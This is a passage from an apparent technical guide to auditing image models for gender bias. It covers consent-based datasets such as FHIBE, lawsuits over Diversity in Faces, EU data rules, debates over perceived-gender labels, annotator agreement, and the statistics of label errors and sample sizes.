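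At $10.75 each, 400 million images, the number used to train CLIP, would cost $4.3 billion. Consent on FHIBE's terms is therefore realistic for test sets but not yet for the largest training sets. Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* reports Xiang's view that such a small evaluation dataset does not solve the problem of training on images taken without consent. According to an interview with her in AI Magazine (2026), many organisations still scrape the web because it is "inexpensive and familiar".

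Sony's teams were checking models with FHIBE before its public release, and Xiang told AIhub in December 2025 that many institutions had downloaded it. Some auditors still used older datasets in 2026. *CIFA* (2026), a method for finding hidden groups that a face model treats badly, uses FairFace, CelebA and UTKFace. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026), a test of models that find a described person in a picture, uses FairFace, PHASE, MIAP and two sets of artificial images. Researchers who want to compare their results with earlier ones have a good reason to keep the same data, so neither choice is a criticism of FHIBE.

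The terms of use may put off others. Unlike FACET, FHIBE allows commercial use, but users may train models on it only to build tools that detect or reduce bias. Hutiri and Hoag add that users may not predict gender, race or similar traits from the images, or evaluate tools for biometric categorisation, emotion recognition, law enforcement and some other high-risk purposes. Repeating Gender Shades with FHIBE would seem to break these rules, even though Xiang and colleagues had CLIP choose gender descriptions for the same images. An auditor planning a similar test should ask Sony first.

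### Who is missing

Hutiri and Hoag are open about the gaps in FHIBE.

- **Language:** All project materials were in English, and participants had to answer two of three multiple-choice questions correctly to prove that they could read it. In many countries this probably favoured people with more schooling.
- **Residence:** Sony excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, of mainland China and of countries under US sanctions.
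- **Age:** There are no children, because Sony considered the privacy problems too serious. Older adults are under-represented and younger ones over-represented.
- **Skin colour and ancestry:** People with African and Asian ancestry are over-represented, and lighter skin is under-represented. About 45 per cent of the images come from Africa, compared with 2 to 3 per cent in COCO, FACET and MIAP.
- **Truthfulness:** Nobody can verify a self-reported age or pronoun from a photograph, so Sony takes the answers at face value.

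The dataset also has few images for each combination of attributes. Age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone together define 1,234 groups, and the median group has nine images.

FHIBE is roughly balanced between the main pronoun groups, so the gaps matter less for comparing "she/her" with "he/him" than for claims about women in general. An audit with FHIBE could easily miss a model that fails on women over 70, and it would not measure how a model performs on girls.

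### Do paid photographs predict behaviour on ordinary ones?

FHIBE is less artificial than a studio collection, because participants could send in pictures they had taken years earlier for their own reasons. But the rules favoured clear photographs of one or two people. Most people in FHIBE stand close to the camera and near the middle of the frame, with most of their body in view.

Xiang and colleagues measured the variety of several datasets with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of substantially different images in a collection.

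| Dataset | People consented | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations, first version | Yes | 28.7 |
| Casual Conversations, second version | Yes | 41.9 |
| FHIBE | Yes | 69.6 |
| COCO | No | 86.2 |
| FACET | No | 93.5 |
| MIAP | No | 151.2 |

FHIBE is much more varied than Casual Conversations but less varied than any of the web datasets. On many tasks, models also scored higher on FHIBE than on web photographs.

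A gender gap may not show up in easy photographs. For example, a detector might find 99 per cent of both women and men who are in full view, but only 70 per cent of women and 80 per cent of men who are partly hidden.

| Share of people partly hidden | Women found | Men found | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.1% | 97.1% | −1 point |
| 50% | 84.5% | 89.5% | −5 points |

The detector is the same in both rows, but the gap is five times as large in the harder dataset.

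Something similar seems to have happened with skin tone. When Xiang and colleagues tested models that detect people, the models did better on darker skin in FHIBE and on lighter skin in FACET. For one of them, Faster R-CNN, the number of visible body landmarks strongly affected the score, and among images with many visible landmarks, the difference between skin tones was no longer significant. The conflicting results may therefore come largely from differences in who is partly hidden in each dataset. But a smaller set of images makes significance harder to reach, so a difference may remain.

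A gap between women and men on FHIBE is still good evidence of a problem, since the photographs are clear and the labels come from the people shown. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that a model treats women and men alike, and an auditor should repeat the test on a web dataset such as FACET or MIAP before concluding that it does.

### The lawsuits over Diversity in Faces

IBM released Diversity in Faces in 2019 to help researchers reduce bias in face recognition. The dataset provided measurements of faces in photographs that people had posted on Flickr, but IBM did not ask the people shown for consent.

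Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get people's consent before collecting scans of their faces and lets individuals sue. On 24 January 2020, a resident sued IBM, accusing it of collecting and sharing the facial scans of more than a million people, according to *Class Action Accuses IBM of ‘Flagrant Violations’ of Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*. *Google, Microsoft, Amazon, FaceFirst Hit with Biometric Privacy Class Actions* (2020) reports that companies that had obtained the dataset were sued under the same law in July.

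| Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| IBM, FaceFirst | Both sides agreed to end the case |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Won without a trial |
| Google | Settled in October 2025 |

Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* explains why Microsoft and Amazon won. The Illinois law does not apply to conduct outside the state, and the courts found that the events had not taken place mainly in Illinois. The plaintiffs also claimed that the two companies had profited unfairly from the data, but that claim failed because employees had not used the facial measurements or improved any product with them.

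Google's case lasted longer. A court dismissed it in March 2024, but the plaintiffs amended their complaint, and Google got only part of the amended version dismissed. Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* reports that the two sides then settled on undisclosed terms. MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) dates the announcement to 10 October 2025.

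Microsoft and Amazon won because of where they had acted and because they had hardly used the data, not because they were trying to reduce bias. An auditor in Illinois who did use such measurements could not rely on either defence. The suits were about measurements of faces, not labels such as "female", so a dataset with gender labels alone carries less risk under this law than one that also maps the position of people's eyes and mouths, as FHIBE does. Sony doesn't explain why it turned away residents of Illinois, but this law is the likely reason.

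### Withdrawn datasets

Many creators of face datasets took them down before any court got involved. Xiang and colleagues looked at 27 datasets that researchers had used for fairness tests and found that the creators of seven had withdrawn them. They seldom gave reasons, but criticism of images scraped without consent had been growing.

As with ImageNet, copies of a dataset stay in circulation after its creator withdraws it. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a huge collection of celebrity faces, in 2019. ArcFace and CurricularFace, two of the models that did worse at matching faces in the "she/her" group, were trained on a cleaned-up copy of it. An auditor who needs a withdrawn dataset to repeat an old result may still find a copy, but then has to justify using pictures that the creator no longer wants to distribute.

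### Is gender sensitive data in the EU?

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, covers race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone.

The GDPR's list of special categories does not include gender, sex or age. An auditor who records only that a person looks like a woman is therefore not handling special category data, although the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply if the person is identifiable, as people in photographs often are. Stricter rules apply if the auditor also records ethnicity. They may also apply if the auditor records skin colour, as in an audit of darker-skinned women, because skin colour can indicate racial origin.

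Pronouns are not on the list either, but their status is less clear because, together with a photograph, they may suggest that someone is transgender. Hutiri and Hoag count pronouns as sensitive and warn that they could expose people to discrimination in some places.

The EU's AI Act originally made an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this exception to companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models. Its stated reason is that harmful bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system, or from systems outside the high-risk class. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

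The new Article 4a, printed in full in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, allows such processing only where it is strictly necessary, and sets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The organisation limits reuse and protects privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
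4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

Because this article bans sharing, a company can label its users' ethnicity to test its own model but cannot publish those labels or give them to an outside auditor. A public dataset with ethnicity labels needs another legal basis, such as the explicit consent that Sony obtained. The condition about other data may become harder to meet as consent-based datasets improve, because a company would have to explain why it could not use one of them instead.

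Article 4a names only providers and deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system, so it may not cover outside auditors. An auditor who runs a model might count as a deployer, but the article leaves this unclear. The Act exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This exemption covers the system, not the researcher, so it would not help an academic who tests a commercial model, and the GDPR still applies.

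Article 4a permits but does not require bias testing for systems outside the high-risk class. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, though Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the high-risk deadlines have moved to 2027 and 2028. These providers may already use sensitive data to prepare.

### Withholding, sharing or publishing the labels

Creators of labelled datasets have to weigh auditors' need for labels on individual images against the interests of the people in them. They have chosen very different solutions.

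| Release choice | Example | What an outside auditor can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only totals published | ImageNet people subtree | See who is in each category | Cannot score a model by gender |
| Labels on request | LAION-400M | Score a model, if the creators agree | The creators decide who can check their work |
| Images and labels after registration | FHIBE | Score a model at once, within the terms of use | Strangers can see the photographs and personal details |
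| Labels under an open licence | MIAP | Score a model and share improved labels | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Image numbers and a script | *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* | Rebuild the test from the original datasets | Fails if the originals disappear |

Whether to restrict access to gender labels depends mostly on consent. The people in ImageNet and LAION-400M never agreed to be labeled by gender, so there is a strong case for restricting access to labels that may be wrong. FHIBE's participants chose their own labels and knew that Sony would publish them.

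Registration also lets Sony contact users when somebody withdraws, which it couldn't do if anyone could copy the file. Withdrawals change the dataset, and users must delete the old version, so nobody can later repeat an audit on exactly the same images. Auditors should record which version they used. If a model's gender gap moves by a point or two between dataset versions, they should rerun the older model on the new images before concluding that the model has changed.

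## Checking what the gender labels mean and how often they are wrong

Before using gender labels, an auditor has to find out what they record and how reliably. Labels can be consistent and still be wrong, as when three annotators all mistake the same woman for a man.

### The case against labelling gender from appearance

Some researchers think that nobody should label gender from appearance. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined 58 papers on automatic gender recognition (classifying people in photographs as female or male) from seven leading journals and conferences. Explicitly or implicitly, 94.8 per cent of the papers treated gender as having only two categories, 72.4 per cent as something that cannot change, and 60.3 per cent as a physical trait. In one paper, the researchers suspected that a face labelled female belonged to a man in a wig, and did not consider that the person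 might be transgender.

Keyes argues that this software harms trans people by misgendering them, which means treating them as a gender they are not. How serious this is depends on the use. A billboard that shows a trans man adverts for dresses is unpleasant, but a system that monitors a public toilet and alerts staff when someone of the "wrong" gender enters could lead to a call to the police. The software also excludes non-binary people, because an architect or researcher who relies on a two-category classifier cannot account for them.

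Adding trans people to the training data would not meet this objection. Keyes argues that people's own knowledge of their gender comes first, so a system that assigns gender from outside is wrong in principle, however accurate it is. Keyes calls a trans-inclusive version of such a system "a contradiction in terms".

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, measured how often facial analysis software misgenders people. They collected 2,450 clear Instagram photographs of single faces, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender, and ran them through services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft.

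| Hashtag | Correct, average of four services | Worst and best service |
|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1%, 100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4%, 99.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4%, 94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7%, 76.0% |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0% | 0%, 0% |

The zeros occur because the services could answer only "male" or "female". The other rates may not hold for trans people in general, because those who post under these hashtags may look different from those who don't. But the differences are large, and they would barely show in an overall score because trans people are a small minority.

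Critics also object that people come to treat labels as facts as they reuse them. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, reviewed the documentation of 92 face databases. Of the 33 that gave a gender for each image, only four described how it was assigned. One used the labels "male" and "attractive woman". Scheuerman and colleagues argue that such databases use visible expression as a stand-in for identity and present the result as neutral, although it depends on the observer. Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021), in *Auto-essentialization*, describe the division into two genders as a tool of colonial power that automated systems now extend.

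### The case for using perceived gender

Researchers who label perceived gender accept much of this criticism. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may not match the people shown, but argue that without such labels nobody can measure how unbalanced a dataset or a model's output is. Gustafson and colleagues say that self-identification is preferable, but they had to rely on annotators because their dataset, FACET, reuses existing photographs.

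Perceived gender is also useful because some stereotypes depend on appearance. If a model calls a surgeon a nurse because of long hair and make-up, it will do so whatever the surgeon's own gender. To test for this stereotype, an auditor needs to know how people look to a viewer. Grouping them by pronouns would put some of them in the wrong group for the test.

Keyes's most serious examples involve systems that act on individuals, such as the toilet alarm. An audit compares averages and makes no decision about anyone. Girrbach and colleagues say that studying whole groups reduces the harm to individuals. They concede that using two categories contributes to the erasure of non-binary people, and they warn that labelling on this scale could make one society's current norms look like objective truth.

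Perceived gender labels are therefore defensible for testing how a model responds to appearance, provided that the documentation calls them perceived gender. They cannot show how well a model treats trans people. Keyes also advises designers to ask whether they need gender as a variable, which is good advice for auditors too. For example, an auditor who suspects that hairstyles cause a model's errors, as the FHIBE results suggested, can label hair length without guessing anyone's gender.

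| Question | Suitable label |
|---|---|
| Does the model link nursing with people who look like women? | Perceived gender |
| How many people in a web dataset look like women? | Perceived gender, with an option for unclear cases |
| Does the model use the right pronouns for people? | Self-reported pronouns |
| Does the model work less well for trans people? | Self-reported gender, and whether the person is trans |
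| Do long hair or headscarves cause errors? | The visible feature itself |

Pronouns alone cannot show whether a model fails trans people, because trans women and other women may all write "she/her".

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Once the labels suit the question, the auditor has to check how reliably annotators assign them. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

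Suppose two annotators label the same 100 people.

| | B says woman | B says man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says woman | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| A says man | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 90 people. If each had handed out 40 "woman" and 60 "man" labels at random, they would have agreed about 52 per cent of the time:

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52

The formula used for PHASE then gives kappa:

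(0.90 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.79

Now suppose the 100 people are firefighters. Annotators A and B each label 10 of them as women, but they agree on only five women and 85 men. They still agree on 90 per cent of people, but chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement, so kappa falls to 0.44. The lower figure is a useful warning because B labels as men half the people A labels as women, so an auditor comparing female and male firefighters can't be sure who the women are.

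Kappa therefore depends on the mix of men and women as well as on the annotators' skill. A kappa value from a balanced dataset is weak evidence of how reliable the labels are in a category that consists mostly of men.

### Agreement on gender, ethnicity and skin colour

Annotators agree much more on gender than on ethnicity or skin colour, as the kappas for PHASE showed. Garcia and colleagues point out that lighting changes how skin looks and that neighbouring skin types are hard to tell apart.

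Agreement on gender is lower when the pictures are harder and annotators can express doubt. Girrbach and colleagues found a kappa of 0.735 among the three models that labelled a sample of LAION-400M, compared with 0.89 among the workers in PHASE. Girrbach's team deliberately included many unclear figures in the sample, and they attribute the disagreement over "male" and "female" to the lack of a standard for what counts as a visible sign of gender. For example, one model may assign a gender based on a jacket where another labels the same person "unclear".

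The choice of pictures can also raise agreement. The two people who checked the LAION-400M labels reached a kappa of 0.654 for ethnicity, well above the 0.41 in PHASE. Girrbach and colleagues explain that they picked the pictures by the labels their classifier had given them. This sample probably contains more people who look typical of a category than a random sample would.

Little evidence exists on whether an annotator's background affects gender labels, though annotators' own gender seems to have had little effect in COCO-gender. For FACET, Gustafson and colleagues had three annotators label each person's skin tone, because people's own skin tone can affect how they see other people's. They had only one annotator label each person's gender, so FACET cannot be used to check for a similar effect on gender labels.

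The survey of PHASE's workers could show whether annotators' backgrounds affect their labels, but the workers were not very varied. Of the 84 workers, 57.1 per cent were men and 42.9 per cent women, and only 14.3 per cent had one of the three darker skin types. Nobody reported another gender, so the data cannot show whether non-binary annotators would label people differently. Garcia and colleagues suspect that the workers agreed on ethnicity as often as they did because their backgrounds were similar.

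### Why agreement does not make a label right

Suppose two annotators label 100 people, and both label the same 10 women as men and everyone else correctly. They agree on every label, so kappa is 1, but 10% of the labels are wrong about the person's gender.

Extra annotators help only if they make different mistakes. If three annotators are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong only about 0.7 per cent of the time. But a majority vote won't correct the label when the same short haircut misleads all three.

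Agreement is better evidence when the label is meant to record perceived gender, because the label is then judged against what viewers see. Girrbach and colleagues argue that a model whose automatic labels agree closely with people's has captured how people perceive gender. This is reasonable as long as the auditor remembers whose perceptions were used, since three American crowdworkers can agree on a label that viewers elsewhere would reject.

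Perceived gender labels can be checked against people's own descriptions of themselves. Keyes cites a 2016 study in which Jisun An and Ingmar Weber ran gender recognition software on Twitter profile pictures. The software labelled as female 82 per cent of the 2,433 users whose profiles contained a word such as "mother" or "girl", and as male 86 per cent of the 2,033 whose profiles contained a word such as "father" or "guy". The remaining cases are not necessarily errors by the software, because a profile picture may show a child or a celebrity. The comparison is still a better test than the one in another study that Keyes quotes, which reported the software's average confidence score for its gender labels, about 95 per cent, as evidence of reliability.

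### The suspected errors in FACET

While testing several models on FACET, Girrbach and colleagues noticed that the models' predictions consistently differed from 10 to 13 per cent of the gender labels. They inspected some of these cases by eye, found labels that looked odd, and concluded that about 10 per cent of FACET's gender labels are probably wrong.

The inspection is good evidence that some labels are wrong. The figure of 10 per cent is much less certain, because the model may be the one making the mistake. If *n* is the share of wrong labels, *m* is the model's own error rate, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, then:

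disagreement = *n* × (1 − *m*) + *m* × (1 − *n*)

The table gives the share of wrong labels for three possible values of *m*.

| Model's own error rate | Wrong labels if it disagrees with 10% | Wrong labels if it disagrees with 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 3.8% |

Girrbach and colleagues trained a classifier whose predictions differed from 5 per cent of the labels in PHASE, so the middle row is a sensible first guess. But FACET may be harder for models. Gustafson and colleagues note that it has more people in face masks than earlier datasets because of the pandemic, and many of its roles involve helmets or uniforms. Girrbach and colleagues say that hidden or ambiguous figures may have caused the mismatches in PHASE.

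A label can be correct even when several models contradict it. Models trained on similar web pictures can share a stereotype, as when four of them classified every firefighter whose face wasn't visible as male. If that happened here, some of the labels counted as wrong are correct labels of women whom the models misclassified as men. Comparing labels with model predictions can also miss errors, because the two will match when both are wrong about the same person.

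Girrbach and colleagues show 25 people for whom two models both disagreed with the annotator's gender label, and say that some of the models' answers look more accurate. They do not report how many of the labels they inspected were wrong. To estimate the share of wrong labels in FACET, new annotators would have to label a random sample of the dataset without seeing the old labels or the models' answers.

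### How wrong labels change a gender gap

Suppose a model scores *W* on women and *M* on men, so the true gap is *W* − *M*. Let *a* be the share of people labelled women who are women, and *b* the share of people labelled men who are men. Each labelled group is then a mixture:

score of those labelled women = *a* × *W* + (1 − *a*) × *M*

score of those labelled men = *b* × *M* + (1 − *b*) × *W*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

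measured gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × (*W* − *M*)

This holds if mislabelling is unrelated to the model's errors within each gender, meaning that women whom annotators labelled as men have the same average score as other women, and likewise for men.

Suppose a model is right about 80 per cent of 1,000 women and 90 per cent of 1,000 men. If annotators mislabel 10 per cent of each group, *a* and *b* are both 0.9, so the multiplier is 0.8 and the measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.

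The gap shrinks more when one group is larger than the other. With 1,000 women and 3,000 men, the same error rate puts 100 women among the men and 300 men among the women. The group labelled women then contains 900 women and 300 men, so *a* is 0.75. The group labelled men contains 2,700 men and 100 women, so *b* is about 0.964. The multiplier is 0.714, which reduces the 10-point gap to about 7.1 points.

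In FACET, annotators labelled about 33,000 people as looking more stereotypically male and 10,000 as looking more stereotypically female. If 10 per cent of these labels were wrong, the effect on a gender bias audit would depend on which ones.

| Who has the 4,300 wrong labels | *a* | *b* | A 10-point gap shrinks to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only women, labelled as men | 100% | 87% | 8.7 points |
| A tenth of the women and a tenth of the men | 64% | 98% | 6.2 points |
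| Only men, labelled as women | 57% | 100% | 5.7 points |

If 10 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women had the wrong label, more than a third of the people labelled female would be men. Anyone browsing the pictures would probably notice that many errors, so either most of the errors are women labelled as men, or fewer than 10 per cent of the labels are wrong.

Under the formula's assumption, wrong labels can shrink a true gap but cannot create one where none exists. An auditor who knows *a* and *b* can estimate the true gap by dividing the measured gap by (*a* + *b* − 1). If *a* and *b* add up to 1, the labels contain no information about gender, so no correction is possible.

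The formula cannot convert a gap based on perceived gender into one based on self-reports. A model probably treats a woman who looks like a man to annotators much as it treats men, so its accuracy for her will not resemble its accuracy for other women. Suppose a model is correct for 80 per cent of people who look like women and 90 per cent of people who look like men, and that a tenth of the women and a tenth of the men look like the other gender. If there are equal numbers of women and men, the gap is 10 points by perceived gender. By self-report, the model is correct for 81 per cent of women and 89 per cent of men, so the gap is 8 points. Both figures are correct, but the 10-point gap measures the model's response to appearance, while the 8-point gap measures the difference in how well it works for women and for men.

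### When hard pictures cause both kinds of error

Blurred or distant figures are hard for both annotators and models, which violates the formula's assumption. The measured gap can then be too small or too large.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and 100 of each are blurred. On clear pictures, the model is correct for 85 per cent of women and 95 per cent of men. On blurred ones, it is correct for half of each group. Annotators correctly label all the people in the clear pictures.

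| How annotators label the blurred figures | Score, labelled women | Score, labelled men | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correctly | 81.5% | 90.5% | −9.0 points |
| All as men | 85.0% | 86.8% | −1.8 points |
| All as women | 78.6% | 95.0% | −16.4 points |

If annotators label every blurred figure a man, the hardest pictures of women move into the men's group, and most of the gap disappears. If they label every blurred figure a woman, the gap nearly doubles. The formula would predict 8.2 points in both cases.

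Labels like these can create a gap in measured accuracy between women and men. If the model were right about 90 per cent of both women and men in clear pictures, and 50 per cent of both in blurred ones, labelling all the blurred figures as men would make its accuracy appear 7.3 percentage points higher for women.

### A short check of the labels

This procedure is for labels of perceived gender. Viewers cannot correct a self-report.

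1. Draw a random sample of, say, 200 people labelled women and 200 labelled men.
2. Have at least two new annotators, preferably from different backgrounds, label each person from a cropped picture. Give them a "cannot tell" option, and hide the old labels and all model answers.
3. Report the percentage agreement and kappa for the whole sample, then for each skin-colour group, role and picture size. A high overall figure can hide a group in which annotators are close to guessing.
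4. Using the labels on which the new annotators agree, estimate *a* and *b*. If both come out at 90 per cent, each has a margin of error of about four points. A measured gap of 8 points then corresponds to a true gap of roughly 9 to 11, before allowing for the margin of error in the measured gap itself.
5. Check whether the model fails more often on mislabelled people than on others of the same gender. If it does, the formula will give the wrong correction, and the auditor should relabel more of the dataset instead.
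6. Compute the gap again without the doubtful cases, such as tiny or hidden figures and people on whom annotators disagreed. If it changes a lot, report both results, because the second one covers only people whose gender is easy to see.

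## Checking that each group has enough images

Accurate labels are of little use if a group has too few images. A dataset of 50,000 people may include only a handful of female electricians, and a model's score on so few images depends heavily on chance. An auditor should therefore count the images in each group before running any model.

### Counting by gender, role and skin tone

FACET includes about 33,000 people perceived as men and 10,000 perceived as women, but these groups become much smaller when divided by role. There are 812 women among the dancers, but only seven among the electricians and seven among the carpenters. Thirteen of the 52 roles have fewer than 50 women, including soccer player (34 women, 1,102 men) and referee (38 women, 694 men). Only one role, bartender, has fewer than 50 men.

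Adding skin tone and age leaves many groups almost empty. Gustafson and colleagues publish totals for each attribute in each role, but not for combinations of attributes. An auditor can estimate the combinations by assuming the attributes are unrelated. For example, 69 of the 861 doctors (8 per cent) have Monk tone 8 among their labels, so about 8 per cent of the 313 female doctors, or 25, should have it.

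| Role | People | Women | Women with tone 8 (estimate) | Of those, over 65 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1,124 | 535 | 41 | 0.9 |
| Doctor | 861 | 313 | 25 | 1.3 |
| Guitarist | 1,279 | 87 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Firefighter | 933 | 34 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

Anyone with the annotation file can replace these estimates with exact counts.

Groups in COCO also become small when they are subdivided. Of the 15,762 images that Dora Zhao and colleagues had labelled, about 3,300 count as female and only 226 show darker-skinned women. If a tenth of those 226 showed a particular activity, an auditor would have about 23 images.

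### How precisely 100 images measure a share

For each ImageNet category, Yang and colleagues had workers label 100 images. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a share is:

margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of images)

If 50 of the 100 images show women, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or about 10 percentage points. The share of women in the whole category could easily be 42 or 58 per cent. That estimate is precise enough to identify a heavily male category, but not to rank two categories at 45 and 55 per cent.

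Small groups are harder to measure. A group with a 6 per cent share, close to the average for images labelled Dark, has about six images in the sample. The Wilson interval, a formula better suited to small counts, gives a range of about 3 to 12 per cent for the group's true share. A group that makes up 2 per cent of a large category would be missing from 13 per cent of such samples, so a count of zero does not prove that the group is absent from the category.

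The margins of error are smaller for small categories, and a category with 100 images has no sampling error because workers labelled every image. The average share of women across all 139 categories has a margin of error below one percentage point. The finding that women are underrepresented overall is therefore much more certain than the figure for any one category.

### How precisely a test measures a gender gap

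A gender gap is less precise than either of the scores behind it, because both contain sampling error. If *W* and *M* are the model's accuracies on women and men, then:

margin on the gap = 1.96 × √(*W* × (1 − *W*) ÷ number of women + *M* × (1 − *M*) ÷ number of men)

With 50 images per gender and an accuracy of 80 per cent for both, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.16 ÷ 50 + 0.16 ÷ 50), or about 16 points. Even if the model is equally accurate for both groups, the measured scores will usually differ. The last column gives the average size of that difference, whichever group scores higher.

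| Images per gender | Margin on the gap | Average gap when there is no true difference |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 points | 9 points |
| 50 | 16 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 11 points | 5 points |
| 400 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 1 point |

An auditor can also work out in advance how many images a test needs. A common target is 80 per cent power, which means that the test would detect a real gap four times out of five. For a 5-point gap at about 80 per cent accuracy:

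images per gender = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.16) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,000

The 0.84 comes from choosing 80 per cent power. If wrong labels shrink the gap from 5 points to 4, the test needs almost 1,600 images per gender.

No role in FACET has 1,000 women. FACET has 34 female and 674 male firefighters, so a test would have 80 per cent power only if the gap between the two groups were at least about 20 percentage points.

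Gustafson and colleagues compare women and men in a role only if the test includes at least 50 of each. This rule removes the least reliable comparisons, but at 80 per cent accuracy the margin of error can still be as large as 16 points. They list CLIP's largest gaps without margins. The table below adds the smallest plausible margins, assuming 80 per cent accuracy and counting everyone in the role. The real margins are probably wider, because the test used only pictures with one labelled person.

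| Role | Women | Men | CLIP's gender gap | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer | 812 | 510 | +21.7 points | 4.4 |
| Nurse | 535 | 322 | +12.9 points | 5.5 |
| Gardener | 173 | 266 | −16.4 points | 7.7 |
| Skateboarder | 88 | 818 | −8.8 points | 8.8 |
| Hairdresser | 85 | 342 | +5.2 points | 9.5 |
| Singer | 428 | 1,013 | −1.6 points | 4.5 |

The gap for dancers is far too large to be sampling error. The gap for hairdressers fits a stereotype, but chance could easily have produced it. The evidence of a gap for skateboarders, the example in FACET's research question, is borderline at best.

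### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Auditors who compare many groups often report a single number, such as the difference between the best and worst scores. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that such summaries exaggerate the true differences on average, because sampling error tends to raise the highest score and lower the lowest.

Chance exaggerates the gap between the best and worst scores more when there are more groups. If a model is 80 per cent accurate for everyone and each group has 50 people, the best and worst scores will differ by about 6 points on average with two groups, 17 with ten and 28 with a hundred. Splitting the same people into more groups widens the gap further, because each group gets smaller. A model that is equally accurate for every group can therefore look less fair just because the auditor used more groups.

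Lum and colleagues recommend reporting the variance of the group scores instead, because its bias is easy to remove:

corrected variance = observed variance − average sampling variance of the groups

Suppose the scores of ten groups of 50 people have a variance of 50 squared percentage points (a standard deviation of 7.1 points). At 80 per cent accuracy, the sampling variance of each score is 80 × 20 ÷ 50 = 32. Subtracting this leaves a corrected variance of 18, so the estimated true standard deviation is 4.2 points. If the corrected variance is negative, the auditor reports zero.

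Calculating a margin of error for this estimate requires a second correction. The bootstrap, a common method, draws many new samples from the existing data and recalculates the estimate for each one. Resampling adds its own random variation, so the auditor must subtract about twice the sampling variance from each new estimate. In simulations with 100 equally accurate groups of 50, 95 per cent confidence intervals never contained the true variance without this second correction, but 99.7 per cent of them did with it. When the groups' true accuracies differed, 94.9 per cent of the corrected intervals contained the true variance.

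Testing all 52 FACET roles at once creates a similar problem. Even if a model treated women and men alike in every role, a test at the usual 5 per cent level would flag two or three roles by chance. The probability of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent, is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93 per cent

With 50 women and 50 men in each role, the largest gap would typically be about 20 points. One strict remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which raises the multiplier in the margin formula from 1.96 to about 3.3. CLIP's gap for dancers easily passes. Its gap for gardeners passes if the test included nearly all the gardeners, but fails if it included only two in five, roughly the share of people in FACET who are alone in their picture. An auditor concerned with particular roles, such as nurses and doctors, can avoid most of this loss of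 sensitivity by choosing those roles before seeing any results.

### Groups and settings that are missing

Some groups are so small, or so poorly recorded, that no calculation can rescue the comparison.

| What is missing | What the datasets contain | Conclusion this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary people | 95 people labelled as outside the binary in FACET; no such label in MIAP or COCO | How well a model works for non-binary people |
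| Older people | About 5% of people in FACET, and 2% of boxes in MIAP | Whether the gender gap in most roles is larger after 65 |
| Children | FACET's youngest group is everyone under 25; MIAP withholds the gender of the young | Whether a model treats girls and boys differently |
| Countries | No country label in FACET; MIAP's source has too many images from North America and Europe | Whether a gap found overall also exists in, say, Indonesia |
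| Domestic settings | No FACET role for cooking, cleaning or childcare; few darker-skinned people indoors in COCO | Whether a model links women with housework, or fails on darker-skinned women at home |

In FACET, 95 people, or 0.2 per cent, are labelled as outside the gender binary. Sixteen roles include none of them, and no role includes more than 14. When Gustafson and colleagues tested a model that outlines people, they had only 50 members of this group. On the most lenient measure, the model succeeded for 92 per cent of them and about 98 per cent of everyone else, a difference equivalent to three of the 50 people.

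Splitting images by age is less of a problem for simple tasks. MIAP's test set contains 1,376 people who look older, enough to find a fairly large gender gap in person detection. Comparisons within an occupation are harder because FACET has only 24 older nurses and 43 older doctors of any gender.

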